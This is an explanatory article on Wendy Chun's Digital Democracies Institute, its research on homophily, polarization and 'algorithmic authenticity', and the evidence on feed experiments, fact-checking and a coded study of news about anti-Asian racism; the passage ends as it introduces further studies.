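# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's Digital Democracies Institute and its research on data and misinformation

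## What is the Digital Democracies Institute, and what problem does it set out to solve?

The media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun founded and directs the Digital Democracies Institute at Simon Fraser University, a public university near Vancouver, Canada. The institute's members come from the humanities, the social sciences and the data sciences, and they study misinformation, online hostility and discriminatory algorithms. Misinformation is false or misleading information, and it is called disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive.

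Chun first studied systems design engineering at the University of Waterloo. In Simon Fraser University's *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Technology and Democracy*, a profile of her work, she traces her turn to the humanities to the Montreal Massacre of 1989, when a gunman murdered fourteen women at an engineering school. It left her with questions that engineering could not answer. She took a doctorate in English at Princeton and then taught for almost two decades at Brown University, where she chaired the Department of Modern Culture and Media, according to a biography from the Berlin arts centre HKW (*Wendy Hui Kyong Chun*, 2025). She returned to Canada as Canada 150 Research Chair in New Media, a federally funded post. She told Solomun (2023) in an interview that she came back because people were testing and using the same methods of amplifying division all over the world, and Canada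 was not immune. Mann (2022), in *SFU Digital Democracies Institute receives $6.22 million funding*, quotes her as saying that she also moved "to do this kind of institutional, large-scale work".

### From group to institute

Chun launched the Digital Democracies Group in January 2019 with money from her research chair. At Simon Fraser University, a group has to apply for formal status as an institute. Under the university's *Revisions to Policy R40.01* (2019), a research centre works mainly within one faculty and answers to its dean, while a research institute normally has at least eight faculty members from two or more faculties and a director who answers to the vice-president for research. Terms normally last five years. On September 9, 2020, the Senate Committee on University Priorities backed Chun's application and sent the Senate a motion for a five-year term. By October, Ketter's *Digital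 Democracies Institute receives grant to combat fake news* (2020) had reported on the institute's grant from the Canada Foundation for Innovation.

Simon Fraser University's application, *Establishment of the Digital Democracies Institute* (2020), begins with the enthusiasts of the mid-1990s, who expected the internet to cure racism, civic apathy and media monopoly. Two decades later, critics blamed it for cyberbullying, conspiracy theories, mass surveillance and the ruin of small businesses. They also blamed the same features, such as anonymity and free participation, that had inspired the early hopes. Chun's long-term goal for the institute was to combat polarization, abusive language and discriminatory algorithms through "alternative data literacies and paradigms for connection". In practice this meant analyzing misinformation historically and technically, developing AI systems that help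 turn hostile exchanges into dialogue, and prototyping networks that draw on critical ethnic studies and Indigenous ways of knowing.

Chun argued that an institute was needed because specialists working in separate fields repeated each other's findings, missed solutions from other disciplines and had no common vocabulary. The institute therefore brought together 23 Simon Fraser researchers from several faculties, 21 outside researchers in fields from political theory to computer science, and 19 partner organizations. Fourteen of the partners were academic, including the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI. Three were non-profits and two were private, one of them a division of the chipmaker Intel.

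A steering committee of five runs the institute: the director, the associate director and three affiliated researchers from at least two faculties. It meets twice a year, decides which grants to pursue, admits new members and chooses later directors. It decides by consensus when possible and otherwise by majority, and the director breaks ties.

By August 2020 the group had secured C$3.669 million. The main grants were these:

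| Funder | Amount (C$) | Investigators or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| John R. Evans Leaders Fund | 725,000 | Shared workspaces and a Network for Social Media Research |
| Canada 150 Research Chairs | 545,000 | Chun |
| UK-Canada AI Initiative | 503,483 | Chun, with Ahmed Al-Rawi |
| Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council | 225,223 | Chun, with Ganaele Langlois |
| Canadian Heritage, Digital Citizen Initiative | 50,000 | Chun and Al-Rawi as co-investigators |

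This money had already paid for the start of three research streams. Beyond Verification studies why misinformation can seem authentic to the people who pass it on. From Hate to Agonism takes its name from the view that democracy needs open conflict between opponents who accept each other as legitimate. Desegregating Network Neighborhoods addresses homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect.

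For the institute's first five years, Chun set targets that outsiders can check. The institute would open at least two new streams and release all its tools as open source, including an AI system to support "democratic counter speech". Each year it would run a two-week summer school in mixed methods for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior faculty. Members would take their findings to policymakers, building on existing contacts in Ottawa and in a transatlantic working group on content moderation. The institute would also apply for a large Partnership Grant from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council to help pay its staff after the first term. These are mostly targets for activity, so the institute could meet them all without reducing misinformation or hostility.

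### After the first term

The institute's first term ended in 2025, and the university has very probably renewed it for another five years. The committee's agenda for November 5, 2025, in Simon Fraser University's *Centres and Institutes Annual Reports* (2025), lists the institute among eleven units under a motion for five-year renewals. The committee votes on renewals itself and then informs the Senate, which received the renewal applications for information on December 1 (Simon Fraser University, 2025). The institute also appears in Simon Fraser University's *Institutes, Centres & Facilities*. That list must be later than the December meeting because it uses a new name that the Senate adopted there for another unit. University policy reserves the title of institute for units in an approved term.

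Chun was still director in July 2026, when Leuphana University's *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory* (2026) announced a talk by her. Simon Fraser University lists Alberto Lusoli, a postdoctoral researcher who studies how AI affects creative work, as deputy director.

A 2026 copy of the Digital Democracies Institute's home page lists Beyond Verification, From Hate to Agonism and Data Fluencies, along with newer projects on cyberwar, imaginative methods, and media, infrastructure and the environment. Chun therefore appears to have kept the promise of two new streams. The US-based Mellon Foundation has funded Data Fluencies since 2022, and the project was certainly active in 2025, when Or Gallery's *Data Fluencies* (2025) advertised an exhibition of work by six artists alongside research from the project. Desegregating Network Neighborhoods is no longer a featured project,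 but the argument behind it is still the clearest statement of what Chun thinks has gone wrong.

### Sorting by likeness

The first of that argument's four steps is that designers of networks take homophily for granted. Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) write in *Living In/difference; or, How to Imagine Ambivalent Networks* that network scientists simply presume that similarity breeds connection. The presumption is useful to a company that knows little about a user, because it can guess the rest from people who resemble her.

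The company then has to measure how closely people resemble each other. If 95 of 100 people like a film, the company learns almost nothing about someone from one more like. Reactions are more useful when 50 people love the film and 50 hate it, because they divide the audience into two groups. In the British Academy talk *Why and how are machine learning algorithms driving polarisation?*, Chun says that early systems weighted likes by controversy for this reason, and gave hatred more weight than liking.

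Next, the system groups users with others who share their likes and hatreds, in what Chun calls network neighborhoods, and treats them accordingly. The introduction to her interview in The New Inquiry's *Reimagining Networks* describes the same logic beyond social media, in search results, advertisements, the price of health care and release on bail.

In the last step, the sorting confirms itself. People can react only to what they see, which depends on the neighborhood they are in. Their reactions then feed back into the system as evidence that the neighborhood already existed. Chun (2018) writes in *Queerying Homophily* that networks "repeatedly enact what they claim only to describe".

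She therefore concludes in the British Academy talk that echo chambers "aren't an accident, they're a goal". She doesn't need so strong a claim, because the four steps would work just as well if the hostility were a by-product. A company may sort its users on purpose to sell advertisements, without wanting the groups to despise each other.

Chun and her colleagues have also traced the origin of the idea of homophily. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word in a 1954 essay on friendship in public housing. Their research compared "Craftown", a cooperative of about 700 white families in New Jersey, with a mixed-race project in Pittsburgh. They did not present homophily as a law. Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues (2019), in *Homophily*, point out that Lazarsfeld and Merton distrusted the old question of whether birds of a feather flock together, calling it "familiar and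 egregiously misleading". Albrecht and colleagues went back to the archive and to an unpublished study on which the essay rests, and found that black and white residents managed to live as neighbors without becoming alike. One housing project cannot refute homophily as a general tendency, but this one is a case of people sharing a place despite a racial difference that a system built on homophily would use to separate them.

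Desegregating Network Neighborhoods based its program on this history. The Social Science Research Council's *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun* describes the aim as combating homophily across platforms, and in her 2018 essay, Chun asks what would happen if engineers built systems that allowed for fluid identities. The two essays on the housing study use history and interpretation to show that designers had a choice, but they do not test whether a different choice would leave people less divided.

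### What happens when researchers change the feed

Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook, let academics run something close to that test. If sorting by likeness drives people apart, less of it should bring them closer. In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) report a three-month experiment with more than 23,000 Facebook users, in which they cut what some of them saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight measures set in advance, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The data do support part of Chun's description. The median American user got about half of their feed from like-minded sources and only about 15% from sources on the other side, though this reflects whom people befriend and follow as well as how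 Facebook ranks posts.

In a companion experiment, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first, again for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their polarization did not change significantly.

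Later work on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 US campaign, they moved posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Feelings toward the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when people saw fewer such posts, and cooled by about two points when they saw more. The change was small, but ten days is a short time. The team varied how hostile the posts were, not how like-minded their authors were, so the result fits Chun's remarks about hatred better than her account of homophily.

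The experiment closest to her fourth step is by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*. In 2023 they assigned about 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved to the algorithmic feed shifted toward conservative positions on several issues, but people who moved off it did not shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off, so the ranking system had changed the network it ranked. This may also help explain why switching off the algorithm at Meta did so little. However, the shift was in one direction and did not split users into two camps, and dislike of the other party did not change significantly in either group.

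Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that all four experiments altered the feeds of scattered individuals for between ten days and three months. Their friends stayed on the ordinary feed, and politicians and publishers went on writing for it. Chun's claim is about a whole network that has sorted people for years, and slightly changing one person's feed within it reveals little about how people would behave if nobody had sorted them. This is a good reply, but if short experiments cannot refute the claim, they cannot confirm it either, and the step from sorting to polarization remains a hypothesis. To test it properly, researchers would have to change the feed for whole towns or campuses at once, for long enough that friendships and publishers could adjust.

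## Why does the institute study authenticity and not only factual accuracy?

The institute's Beyond Verification project studies why people believe false stories. Sorting people by likeness affects who sees these stories, but it does not explain why they believe them. Verification means checking whether a claim is factually true. A claim is authentic if it seems real, sincere or true to a particular audience, whether or not it is accurate. The project's members argue that people pass on misinformation because it feels authentic to them, and that it often still feels authentic after the facts are corrected.

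Chun set out the argument during the Covid-19 pandemic in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, a US non-profit. She begins with the limits of fact-checking. Fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of rumors, many of which spread privately. Corrections often miss the people who saw the original story, and they can keep a debunked story alive. Even people who care about accuracy share stories they find compelling. Some also treat clear evidence as suspicious in itself. Believers in conspiracy theories call their conversion "red-pilling", after the film *The Matrix*, whose hero takes a red pill and learns that his world is a computer simulation.

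Chun then asks what people respond to if not the facts. Commentators described the 2016 US presidential election both as the one that made fake news normal and as the "authenticity election", and Donald Trump scored high on both fake news and authenticity. In Chun's account, Trump and the left-wing candidate Bernie Sanders seemed authentic because they appeared to say what they believed rather than what voters wanted to hear. A candidate can seem authentic in this way while getting the facts wrong. Chun therefore wants researchers to ask why people distrust the mainstream media and also how doubting CNN leads someone to trust Breitbart, a right-wing news site.

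The institute studies authenticity because even true stories need to seem authentic to their audience. Chun chaired a workshop on this theme for the Social Science Research Council, with speakers on subjects from QAnon to technology for the elderly. The workshop led to the council's essay series *Beyond Disinformation*, whose premise is that authenticity is always relational, because somebody has to judge it. In one of the essays, Nelanthi Hewa writes that survivors of sexual assault have to make themselves transparent to huge audiences before people will believe them.

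Finally, Chun argues that the feeling of authenticity follows rules that researchers can study. How-to guides teach business leaders and social media personalities to be authentic, and reality television follows a tight format to produce spontaneity.

### What makes authenticity algorithmic

Chun calls this idea algorithmic authenticity and introduced it in her 2021 book *Discriminating Data*. Anthony Burton, then a doctoral student at Simon Fraser, was the lead author of a book on it, *Algorithmic Authenticity* (2023), written with Chun and twelve others. *Algorithmic Authenticity* defines an algorithm broadly, as a set procedure that produces regular results from given inputs, with or without a computer.

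In one sense of the term, performances of sincerity follow a formula. Someone confesses something personal to a camera. With the right audience, the confession gets likes and views, so other people copy the method.

The term also describes what platforms need from their users. A company that predicts people's behavior from their past behavior needs to know that each record belongs to one person and reflects what that person really does. Users who follow the advice to "be true to yourself" therefore provide more reliable data. Chun quotes Randi Zuckerberg, Facebook's marketing director, who argued in 2011 that online anonymity "has to go away" for the sake of safety. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had made a similar case a year earlier. When people use a Google or Facebook account to log in elsewhere, they help tie their shopping, dating preferences and even fitness tracker steps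 to a single identity, which gives platforms better data for grouping them with similar people.

These two senses of authenticity have less in common than the shared name suggests. Advertisers don't need users to be sincere. If a teenager "likes" a band online only to impress his friends, that like may still predict what he will buy. A platform needs each account to belong to one person who behaves consistently, whether or not that person is sincere.

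The companies' appeal to safety also confuses security with trust, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguished in 2001. Security protects people from dangerous outsiders, using padlocks and cameras offline and passwords online. Trust means accepting a risk without a guarantee, so people who are perfectly secure don't need it. Security also offers little protection against insiders. Chun's example is revenge porn, which depends on an image first shared in confidence. A platform can know who all its users are and still give them no reason to trust one another.

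### From biometrics to reality television

Burton and colleagues divide their book into four parts, on authentication, politics, relations and performance. Authentication is the process by which a person, community or machine accepts something as authentic. Machines cannot judge a person as a whole, so engineers have them compare her with a stored set of features. Engineers choose features in advance that separate one class of people from another, and these usually mean little to a human observer. A biometric scanner, for example, measures a traveler, compares the measurements with a record and returns a yes or a no. Burton and colleagues see a similar narrowing in fact-checking, where a verdict of true or false replaces the long arguments by which scientists establish a fact.

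The part on politics goes back to the American counterculture of the 1960s, whose members wanted to be themselves but took the same drugs and joined the same spiritual movements. It ends with present-day populists, who meet a demand for politicians who seem real. In the book's main example, the 2016 election, Trump appeared genuine because he broke the rules of political speech, while critics dismissed Hillary Clinton's every move as rehearsed. Yet Trump was repeating an act from his years on reality television. Many people pointed this out at the time, but it had little effect on his supporters.

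In the part on relations, the authors ask who gets to decide what counts as authentic. They draw on the anthropologist Elizabeth Povinelli, who found that the Australian state expected Indigenous people to perform an "authentic difference" in return for laws that made amends. Under such a standard, a community that has changed over time can look inauthentic and lose its claim. Authenticity here is a condition that the powerful set for the less powerful, unlike the authenticity that makes a political candidate appealing.

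The part on performance includes reality television, where viewers take a contestant's loss of composure as proof that the emotion is real. The media scholar Alla Gadassik reports that producers often exhaust contestants or give them large amounts of alcohol to provoke these moments. The emotion may be sincere even though the producers planned for it.

### What fact-checks change

One argument for studying authenticity is that fact-checking fails. Burton and colleagues write that it "doesn't seem to change much at the polling booth", and cite an experiment from *Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017). In November 2015, 1,776 Americans rated how much they believed eight statements from Trump's campaign, using a scale of 0 to 10. Four were true and four were false, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. Some participants saw Trump's name on the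 statements and others saw no source. Everyone then read a short explanation of why each statement was true or false, and rated the statements again either immediately or a week later.

Attributing the statements to Trump made his Republican supporters believe them more and Democrats believe them less, as Chun would expect. But the corrections substantially reduced belief in the false statements among both Democrats and Republicans, and no group came to believe them more strongly. Part of the gain disappeared within a week. Support for Trump hardly changed. His supporters accepted that he had been wrong and still intended to vote for him. Burton and colleagues mention only this last result.

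In a further experiment, the researchers attributed the corrections to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan website. This made little difference, even though participants cared who had made the original claim. That result does not fit easily with a theory about trust.

Even the finding on votes may partly reflect the study's design, because each participant learned that Trump had been right as often as wrong. In *Does truth matter to voters?*, Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018), a team that included the original researchers, varied the ratio of true to false statements. They showed 370 Australians statements by one of two party leaders. Support for the politician stayed the same when four false statements came with four true ones, but fell when they came with only one, even among people who favored his party. In the second case, feelings toward the politician dropped from 0.48 to 0.39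 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an unpublished American follow-up with statements by Trump and Sanders, they dropped only from 0.45 to 0.43. These results suggest that truth matters to some voters, though apparently less in the United States.

Later evidence mostly suggests that fact-checks make people's beliefs more accurate. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which fact-checks shifted political beliefs by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a fact-check ended up with more accurate beliefs than roughly 61% of those who did not. A meta-analysis of 75 studies found no reliable effect of corrections on scientific misinformation, but Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, Dolan (2026)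 reports on a meta-analysis in which direct fact-checking was among the approaches that modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, Chun's hardest case.

Research on social media warning labels supports both sides. The labels reduced belief in false content by 27.6% on average, but by only 12.9%, about half as much, among people with little trust in fact-checkers. The figures are cited in *Fact-checking works* (2024), a summary by Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organization with an obvious interest in showing that fact-checking works.

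Fact-checking also has practical limits. According to *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), the effects of fact-checks largely fade within two weeks, although reminders make them last longer. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) notes that professional fact-checkers never reach most claims and usually publish their verdicts after a false story has spread. X has tried to widen coverage with Community Notes, which lets users write corrections and displays those that people with different views rate as helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the notes moderately reduce the spread of misinformation but often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers. The notes also do not seem to make corrected users post fewer misleading claims, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting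 by corrected users* (2026).

The project's members have not always described this record consistently. In an interview for Simon Fraser University's *Understanding authenticity in the age of information disorder*, Burton and Chun say that fact-checking is important but not enough, and a few answers later that it "doesn't work". The project's 2026 position is more careful. Lusoli, Burton and colleagues (2026) call fact-checking "necessary but insufficient" in their introduction to a collection of new articles, also called *Beyond Verification*. The evidence supports their wording and contradicts the claim that fact-checking doesn't work.

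It is less clear that authenticity is what fact-checking lacks. If corrections are scarce, late and soon forgotten, the obvious remedies are to publish more of them, sooner, and to remind people of them. Authenticity is more useful for explaining why people accept a correction but keep their wider opinions. Trump's supporters still supported him after accepting corrections, and participants in the experiments behind *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* did not change their views of the war. A simpler explanation for both is that these opinions may not depend on the corrected claims. Someone who learns that Trump was wrong about vaccines may still prefer his tax policy, and may never have supported him because of what he said about vaccines. To show that authenticity makes the difference, researchers would have to vary how authentic a politician seems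 while keeping his policies and accuracy the same.

### Can the idea be tested, and is it safe?

Such an experiment would need a definition of authenticity narrow enough to measure. Burton and colleagues apply the term to passwords, photographs, racial identity, brands and presidential candidates, which do not obviously share a property. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman (2024), who write about the design of social media, distinguish subjective from objective authenticity and note that the two often conflict. A real-name rule makes it easier to trust that users are who they say they are, but it can make it harder for some of them to be themselves. If one kind of authenticity can rise while the other falls, a theory about authenticity in general will not predict much.

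The word "algorithmic" raises a similar problem. By the book's definition, an algorithm gives regular results from given inputs, yet breaking the rules worked for Trump and would ruin many other candidates. The book's answer is that the audience is also an input, and that Trump's rule-breaking worked on the right one. That is reasonable if researchers can identify the right audience beforehand, but circular if they recognize it only by its approval. The institute has since looked for regular features in 117 news stories, and Sylvester, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic, But Polyphonic* that the common ones "were not reliable indicators of authenticity".

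The best defense of the book is that it was meant as a survey, not a testable theory. Its subtitle is *An Overview*, and Burton writes in the acknowledgments that it began as a homage to *Keywords*, Raymond Williams's study of the vocabulary of culture and society. Its breadth suits a guide to what different disciplines mean by authenticity, but such a guide cannot also establish that authenticity drives the spread of misinformation, a claim that Lusoli and colleagues now make with some confidence.

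Burton and colleagues themselves raise a more political worry, that scholars who look beyond whether claims are true or false will weaken the defense of facts when it is most needed. They ask what good it does for everyone to express themselves in a society that cannot imagine a shared idea of truth. They also note that Bruno Latour, who argued in the 1970s that scientists establish facts through social processes, later stressed the limits of that analysis. But they are wary of fact-checking systems that only separate true from false because, as the sociologist Noortje Marres warns, these systems can set knowing experts against an undiscerning public.

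Chun argues that debating facts can itself do harm. Decades of debate about whether climate change exists delayed action on it, and she would rather study the motives and effects of such disputes than prolong them. This is persuasive advice about where to spend effort, but only because scientists have already settled that climate change is real. The project also relies on verification, since nobody can study why people believe misinformation without first establishing that it is false or misleading. Chun's position is consistent, because she accepts that fact-checking is important. But readers who hear only the slogan about moving beyond true and false may miss how much of the work depends on telling them apart.

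### When machines perform authenticity

Generative AI has made both the theory and its weaknesses more pressing. In the 2023 book, Burton and colleagues observe that text from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could sometimes pass for human writing, and they describe a bot that used it to post on a large Reddit forum that year. They also repeat the criticisms that the model lost coherence in longer passages and that such models lack systematic reasoning. Neither is a safe assumption now, because current models write long, coherent documents and solve research problems in mathematics. Readers can therefore no longer rely on awkward prose or muddled logic to identify machine writing.

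Lusoli and colleagues extend the argument to AI. They write that if authenticity was already a performance, AI makes it cheaper, more scalable and "more self-contradictory". They don't explain the contradiction, but it presumably lies in mass-producing something that people value for being genuine. They present this as a direction for future work and offer no measurements, though the claim about cost hardly needs them, since one person can now use AI to produce thousands of confessions that sound heartfelt in an afternoon.

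The project's own theory gives some reason to doubt that more people will believe generated messages. If communities decide what is authentic, large amounts of plausible text from strangers may persuade few people, while an influencer whom people already trust could use the same tools to persuade many. Researchers could test this by having trusted and unknown accounts post identical generated messages.

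Lusoli and colleagues go too far when they describe AI-generated content as neither true nor false "in any straightforward sense". The claim that vaccines cause autism is false even if a model generated it because the words were probable, and a fact-checker can show why. AI could also make fact-checking cheaper. Trust would still matter, though. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) found in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* that people's existing beliefs bias their reactions to automated fact-checkers.

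## What has the Beyond Verification project found?

Chun argues that authenticity follows rules. If so, researchers should be able to find those rules in a text. Sylvester and colleagues, including Chun, looked for them in 117 North American news stories about anti-Asian racism during the Covid-19 pandemic. They identified features that often appear in passages that seem authentic, but their coders frequently disagreed about which feature a passage contained. The study is the closest the project has come to testing its theory. It appeared in 2026 with eight other articles, most of them by scholars at other universities.

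### How the news study worked

The stories are in English, date from early 2020 to early 2022, and form three batches. The team found the first two, of 31 and 58 stories, by searching news databases and outlets' archives for terms such as "anti-Asian" and "Stop AAPI Hate". The third has 28 stories that X users linked to in 2022 in posts with the hashtag #wuhanflu, which blames the virus on the Chinese city where doctors first identified it. The sources range from the Associated Press and Canada's public broadcaster to partisan sites such as RedState. The team did not rate the stories for accuracy, so the study cannot show whether false stories seem more or less authentic than true ones.

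Six university research assistants did the coding, in two groups of three. The team taught them theories of authenticity but told them to follow their own sensibilities. The first group read the stories and highlighted short passages that they found authentic. If at least two of the three highlighted a passage, it went to the second group, who labeled it with features from a list that the team had drawn from earlier scholarship. These coders could split a passage into parts, but they could not give the same words two labels. The first group produced 3,768 passages. After the team removed data that fewer than three coders had labeled, 9,509 coded units remained, in six categories:

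| Category | What coders looked for | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culturally authenticating rhetoric | Humor, figures of speech, urgency, and language that includes people in a culture or excludes them from it | 3,391 | 35.7% |
| Social validation | Appeals to data, experts, institutions, rights or values | 2,663 | 28.0% |
| Transgression of conventions | Attacks on the mainstream, impatience with it, disregard for moral norms | 1,742 | 18.3% |
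| Emotional intensity | Positive or negative feelings about oneself or others | 881 | 9.3% |
| Self-authentication | Spontaneity and emphasis on the self | 521 | 5.5% |
| Branding | Calls to take part, and links to or distance from events and values | 311 | 3.3% |

The most common single feature was an appeal to data or logic (1,193 units), followed by language that excludes people or ideas (1,128) and language that includes them (988). Sylvester and colleagues conclude that news usually seems authentic because it cites evidence, appeals to a shared culture or challenges the status quo, and seldom because it expresses personal feeling.

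These counts have no baseline, because the second group labeled only passages that the first group had found authentic. Journalists cite data and experts in most stories, so the same features may be just as common in the passages that nobody highlighted. Labeling a sample of those passages would have shown which features were more common in the authentic ones.

### Where the coders disagreed

To measure agreement, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

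alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that coders agree no more than chance would predict. Several of the article's scores are negative, which means that coders agreed less than chance would predict, although the article describes 0 as "absolute disagreement". Researchers usually discard features that score below 0.67. Sylvester and colleagues kept the low-scoring features because they expected people to disagree about authenticity and wanted to know where.

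| Feature | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | #wuhanflu batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data or logic | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.321 |
| Experts or public figures | 0.717 | 0.773 | 0.424 |
| Inclusion | 0.404 | 0.468 | 0.267 |
| Exclusion | 0.356 | 0.491 | 0.356 |
| Attacks on the mainstream | 0.514 | 0.317 | 0.377 |
| Impatience | 0.058 | 0.100 | 0.064 |

Data and experts were the only features on which agreement between coders reached 0.67 in both of the first two batches. Agreement on both fell sharply in the third batch, the #wuhanflu stories. Coders disagreed about data 27% as often as chance would predict in the first batch and 68% as often in the third. Most of the #wuhanflu stories seemed to support the disputed claim that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Sylvester and colleagues conclude that data and experts are less reliable signs of authenticity when writers use them to support a controversial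 claim.

By the coders' count, the stories that people shared under the hostile hashtag #wuhanflu appealed to evidence more often than the rest, so a lack of evidence does not explain the drop. Data or logic made up 18% of the units in that batch, compared with about 11% in each of the others. Experts and public figures made up 11%, compared with 8% and 5%.

Agreement did not fall sharply on every measure. All three coders chose the same feature for 32% of the units in the #wuhanflu batch and 30% in each of the others. The article reports that agreement fell for every feature except attacks on the mainstream, but its own scores rose for several other features, though some of those scores are based on very few units.

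Still, alpha measures only whether coders chose the same label, not whether they found the evidence convincing. One story in the corpus accuses Beijing of leaving a gene sequence out of the genome it published. One coder might label this as data and another as an attack, even if both find it equally convincing. The third batch also differs from the others in its sources and in how the team collected it. A more controlled test would compare how coders label the same statistic when it supports a controversial claim and when it supports an ordinary one.

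Sylvester and colleagues explain the disagreement by calling authenticity "polyphonic", meaning it can appear in several ways at once. They compare it to one-way encryption, which is easy to carry out but hard to reverse. Even if a writer follows a formula for authenticity, a reader cannot recover it from the finished story.

The coding rules probably produced some of this polyphony. When a story quotes a doctor on infection rates, the same words can be both an expert's statement and data. A coder who saw both had to choose one or split the sentence, so the study could count two coders as disagreeing even if they understood the sentence the same way. Unclear definitions probably contributed too. Agreement on impatience was barely above chance, which suggests that the coders did not share an idea of what the label meant. The team acknowledges that coders may have interpreted the list differently,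 but does not examine how much this mattered.

The comparison with encryption also suggests a better test. People who know an encryption procedure can show that they do by running it. Likewise, researchers who think they know the formula for authentic news could write stories with and without the relevant features and ask ordinary readers which seem authentic.

### Is exclusion part of every authentic story?

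The team also used the Jaccard index to examine whether coders disagreed because some features resemble each other. The index divides the number of cases that contain both features by the number that contain at least one, so 0 means that the two never occur together and 1 means that they always do. Exclusion scored 0.707 with inclusion, 0.706 with data, 0.612 with experts and 0.552 with attacks on the mainstream. Sylvester and colleagues conclude that every feature closely resembles exclusion, and that a news story establishes its authenticity in relation to some excluded outsider.

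Whether the scores support this depends on whether the team counted features by passage or by news story. Sylvester and colleagues describe counting by passage in their methods, but in their results they write of similarity "across news stories". They very probably counted by story, because the scores are very hard to reconcile with counting by passage. If they had counted by passage, each Jaccard score for exclusion could not exceed the share of exclusion passages that also contained the other feature. The seven published scores for exclusion add up to about 4.2, so the average exclusion passage would have needed more than four other features, or more than five in total. But the average passage received only about three labels from all its coders combined.

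If so, common features will overlap even when they are unrelated. Suppose two unrelated features each appear in 80% of stories. Both will appear in 64% of stories (0.8 × 0.8) and at least one in 96%, which gives a Jaccard score of 0.67. At 83%, the score rises to 0.71, which is about the score for exclusion and inclusion, and for exclusion and data. Coders assigned each of these three features more than eight times per story on average, so each could easily appear in 83% of stories.

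The team does not report whether the overlap is greater than chance would produce, as it would have to be if the link were real. The team also published scores for exclusion paired with only seven of the 23 other named features, too few to support a claim about all of them.

### Asia as an outside

The close reading gives better evidence for the argument about exclusion. Sylvester and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language reflects and sustains power relations. They focused on passages where two of the three coders agreed.

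In one story, Chinese Canadians complain that they face racism even though many "don't really identify with anything in China". Coders found both inclusion and exclusion in such language. The speakers claim a place in Canada by distancing themselves from China. Another story mentions reports that Chinese Canadians were acting on China's behalf. A third, on China's lockdowns, stresses that even skeptical experts outside the country were impressed. The team takes this as a sign that writers had to separate expertise from Asia for it to be taken seriously.

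Sylvester and colleagues argue from such passages that the stories present Asian Americans and Canadians as part of North America but Asia, and especially China, as foreign. On this view, North American multiculturalism includes Asian people only if whatever is Asian about them belongs somewhere else, and they can be seen as foreigners again when China looks like a threat. This would explain why coders had trouble telling inclusion from exclusion, since one sentence can express both.

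The passage about the Chinese Canadians fits this reading very well, but other passages have simpler explanations. A reporter may quote experts outside China, whatever their ethnicity, because they are independent of its government. Accusing Beijing of hiding data also does not in itself cast Asian people as outsiders, since journalists accuse their own governments of the same thing.

The choice of topic also matters, because the team searched for stories about hostility toward Asians, and many of these are about who belongs in North America. Exclusion might be much rarer in stories about wildfires or interest rates. Sylvester and colleagues accept that the frequencies may differ for other subjects, but without a comparison topic they cannot tell whether a pattern is characteristic of authentic news or only of news about racism.

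In their introduction to the collected articles, Lusoli and colleagues claim more than the study supports. They write that stories "feel authentic to audiences" when they draw sharp boundaries around who belongs. The study's only audience was six assistants trained in theories of authenticity, and nobody asked them whether they believed the stories or would share them.

### What the other studies add

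The collected articles come from a pre-conference that the institute organized in Toronto in 2023, alongside the International Communication Association's conference. The *International Journal of Communication* published nine of them as a special section, with an introduction and an afterword. In *Misinformation, Disinformation and Authenticity*, Lusoli presents the section as the result of a multi-year project that the institute led.

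At least two of the nine articles are by people who have worked at the institute. One is the news study, and the other is by Esther Weltevrede of the University of Amsterdam and Anthony Burton, whom meson press' *Anthony Glyn Burton* describes as a fellow of the institute. They recorded the network traffic of dating apps while using them, and found that the apps' hidden operations run ahead of what users do.

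Scholars based elsewhere wrote the four studies below, and two of the teams had their own funding, from the European Commission and the US-based Knight Foundation. None of these studies tests whether authenticity makes people believe or share misinformation.

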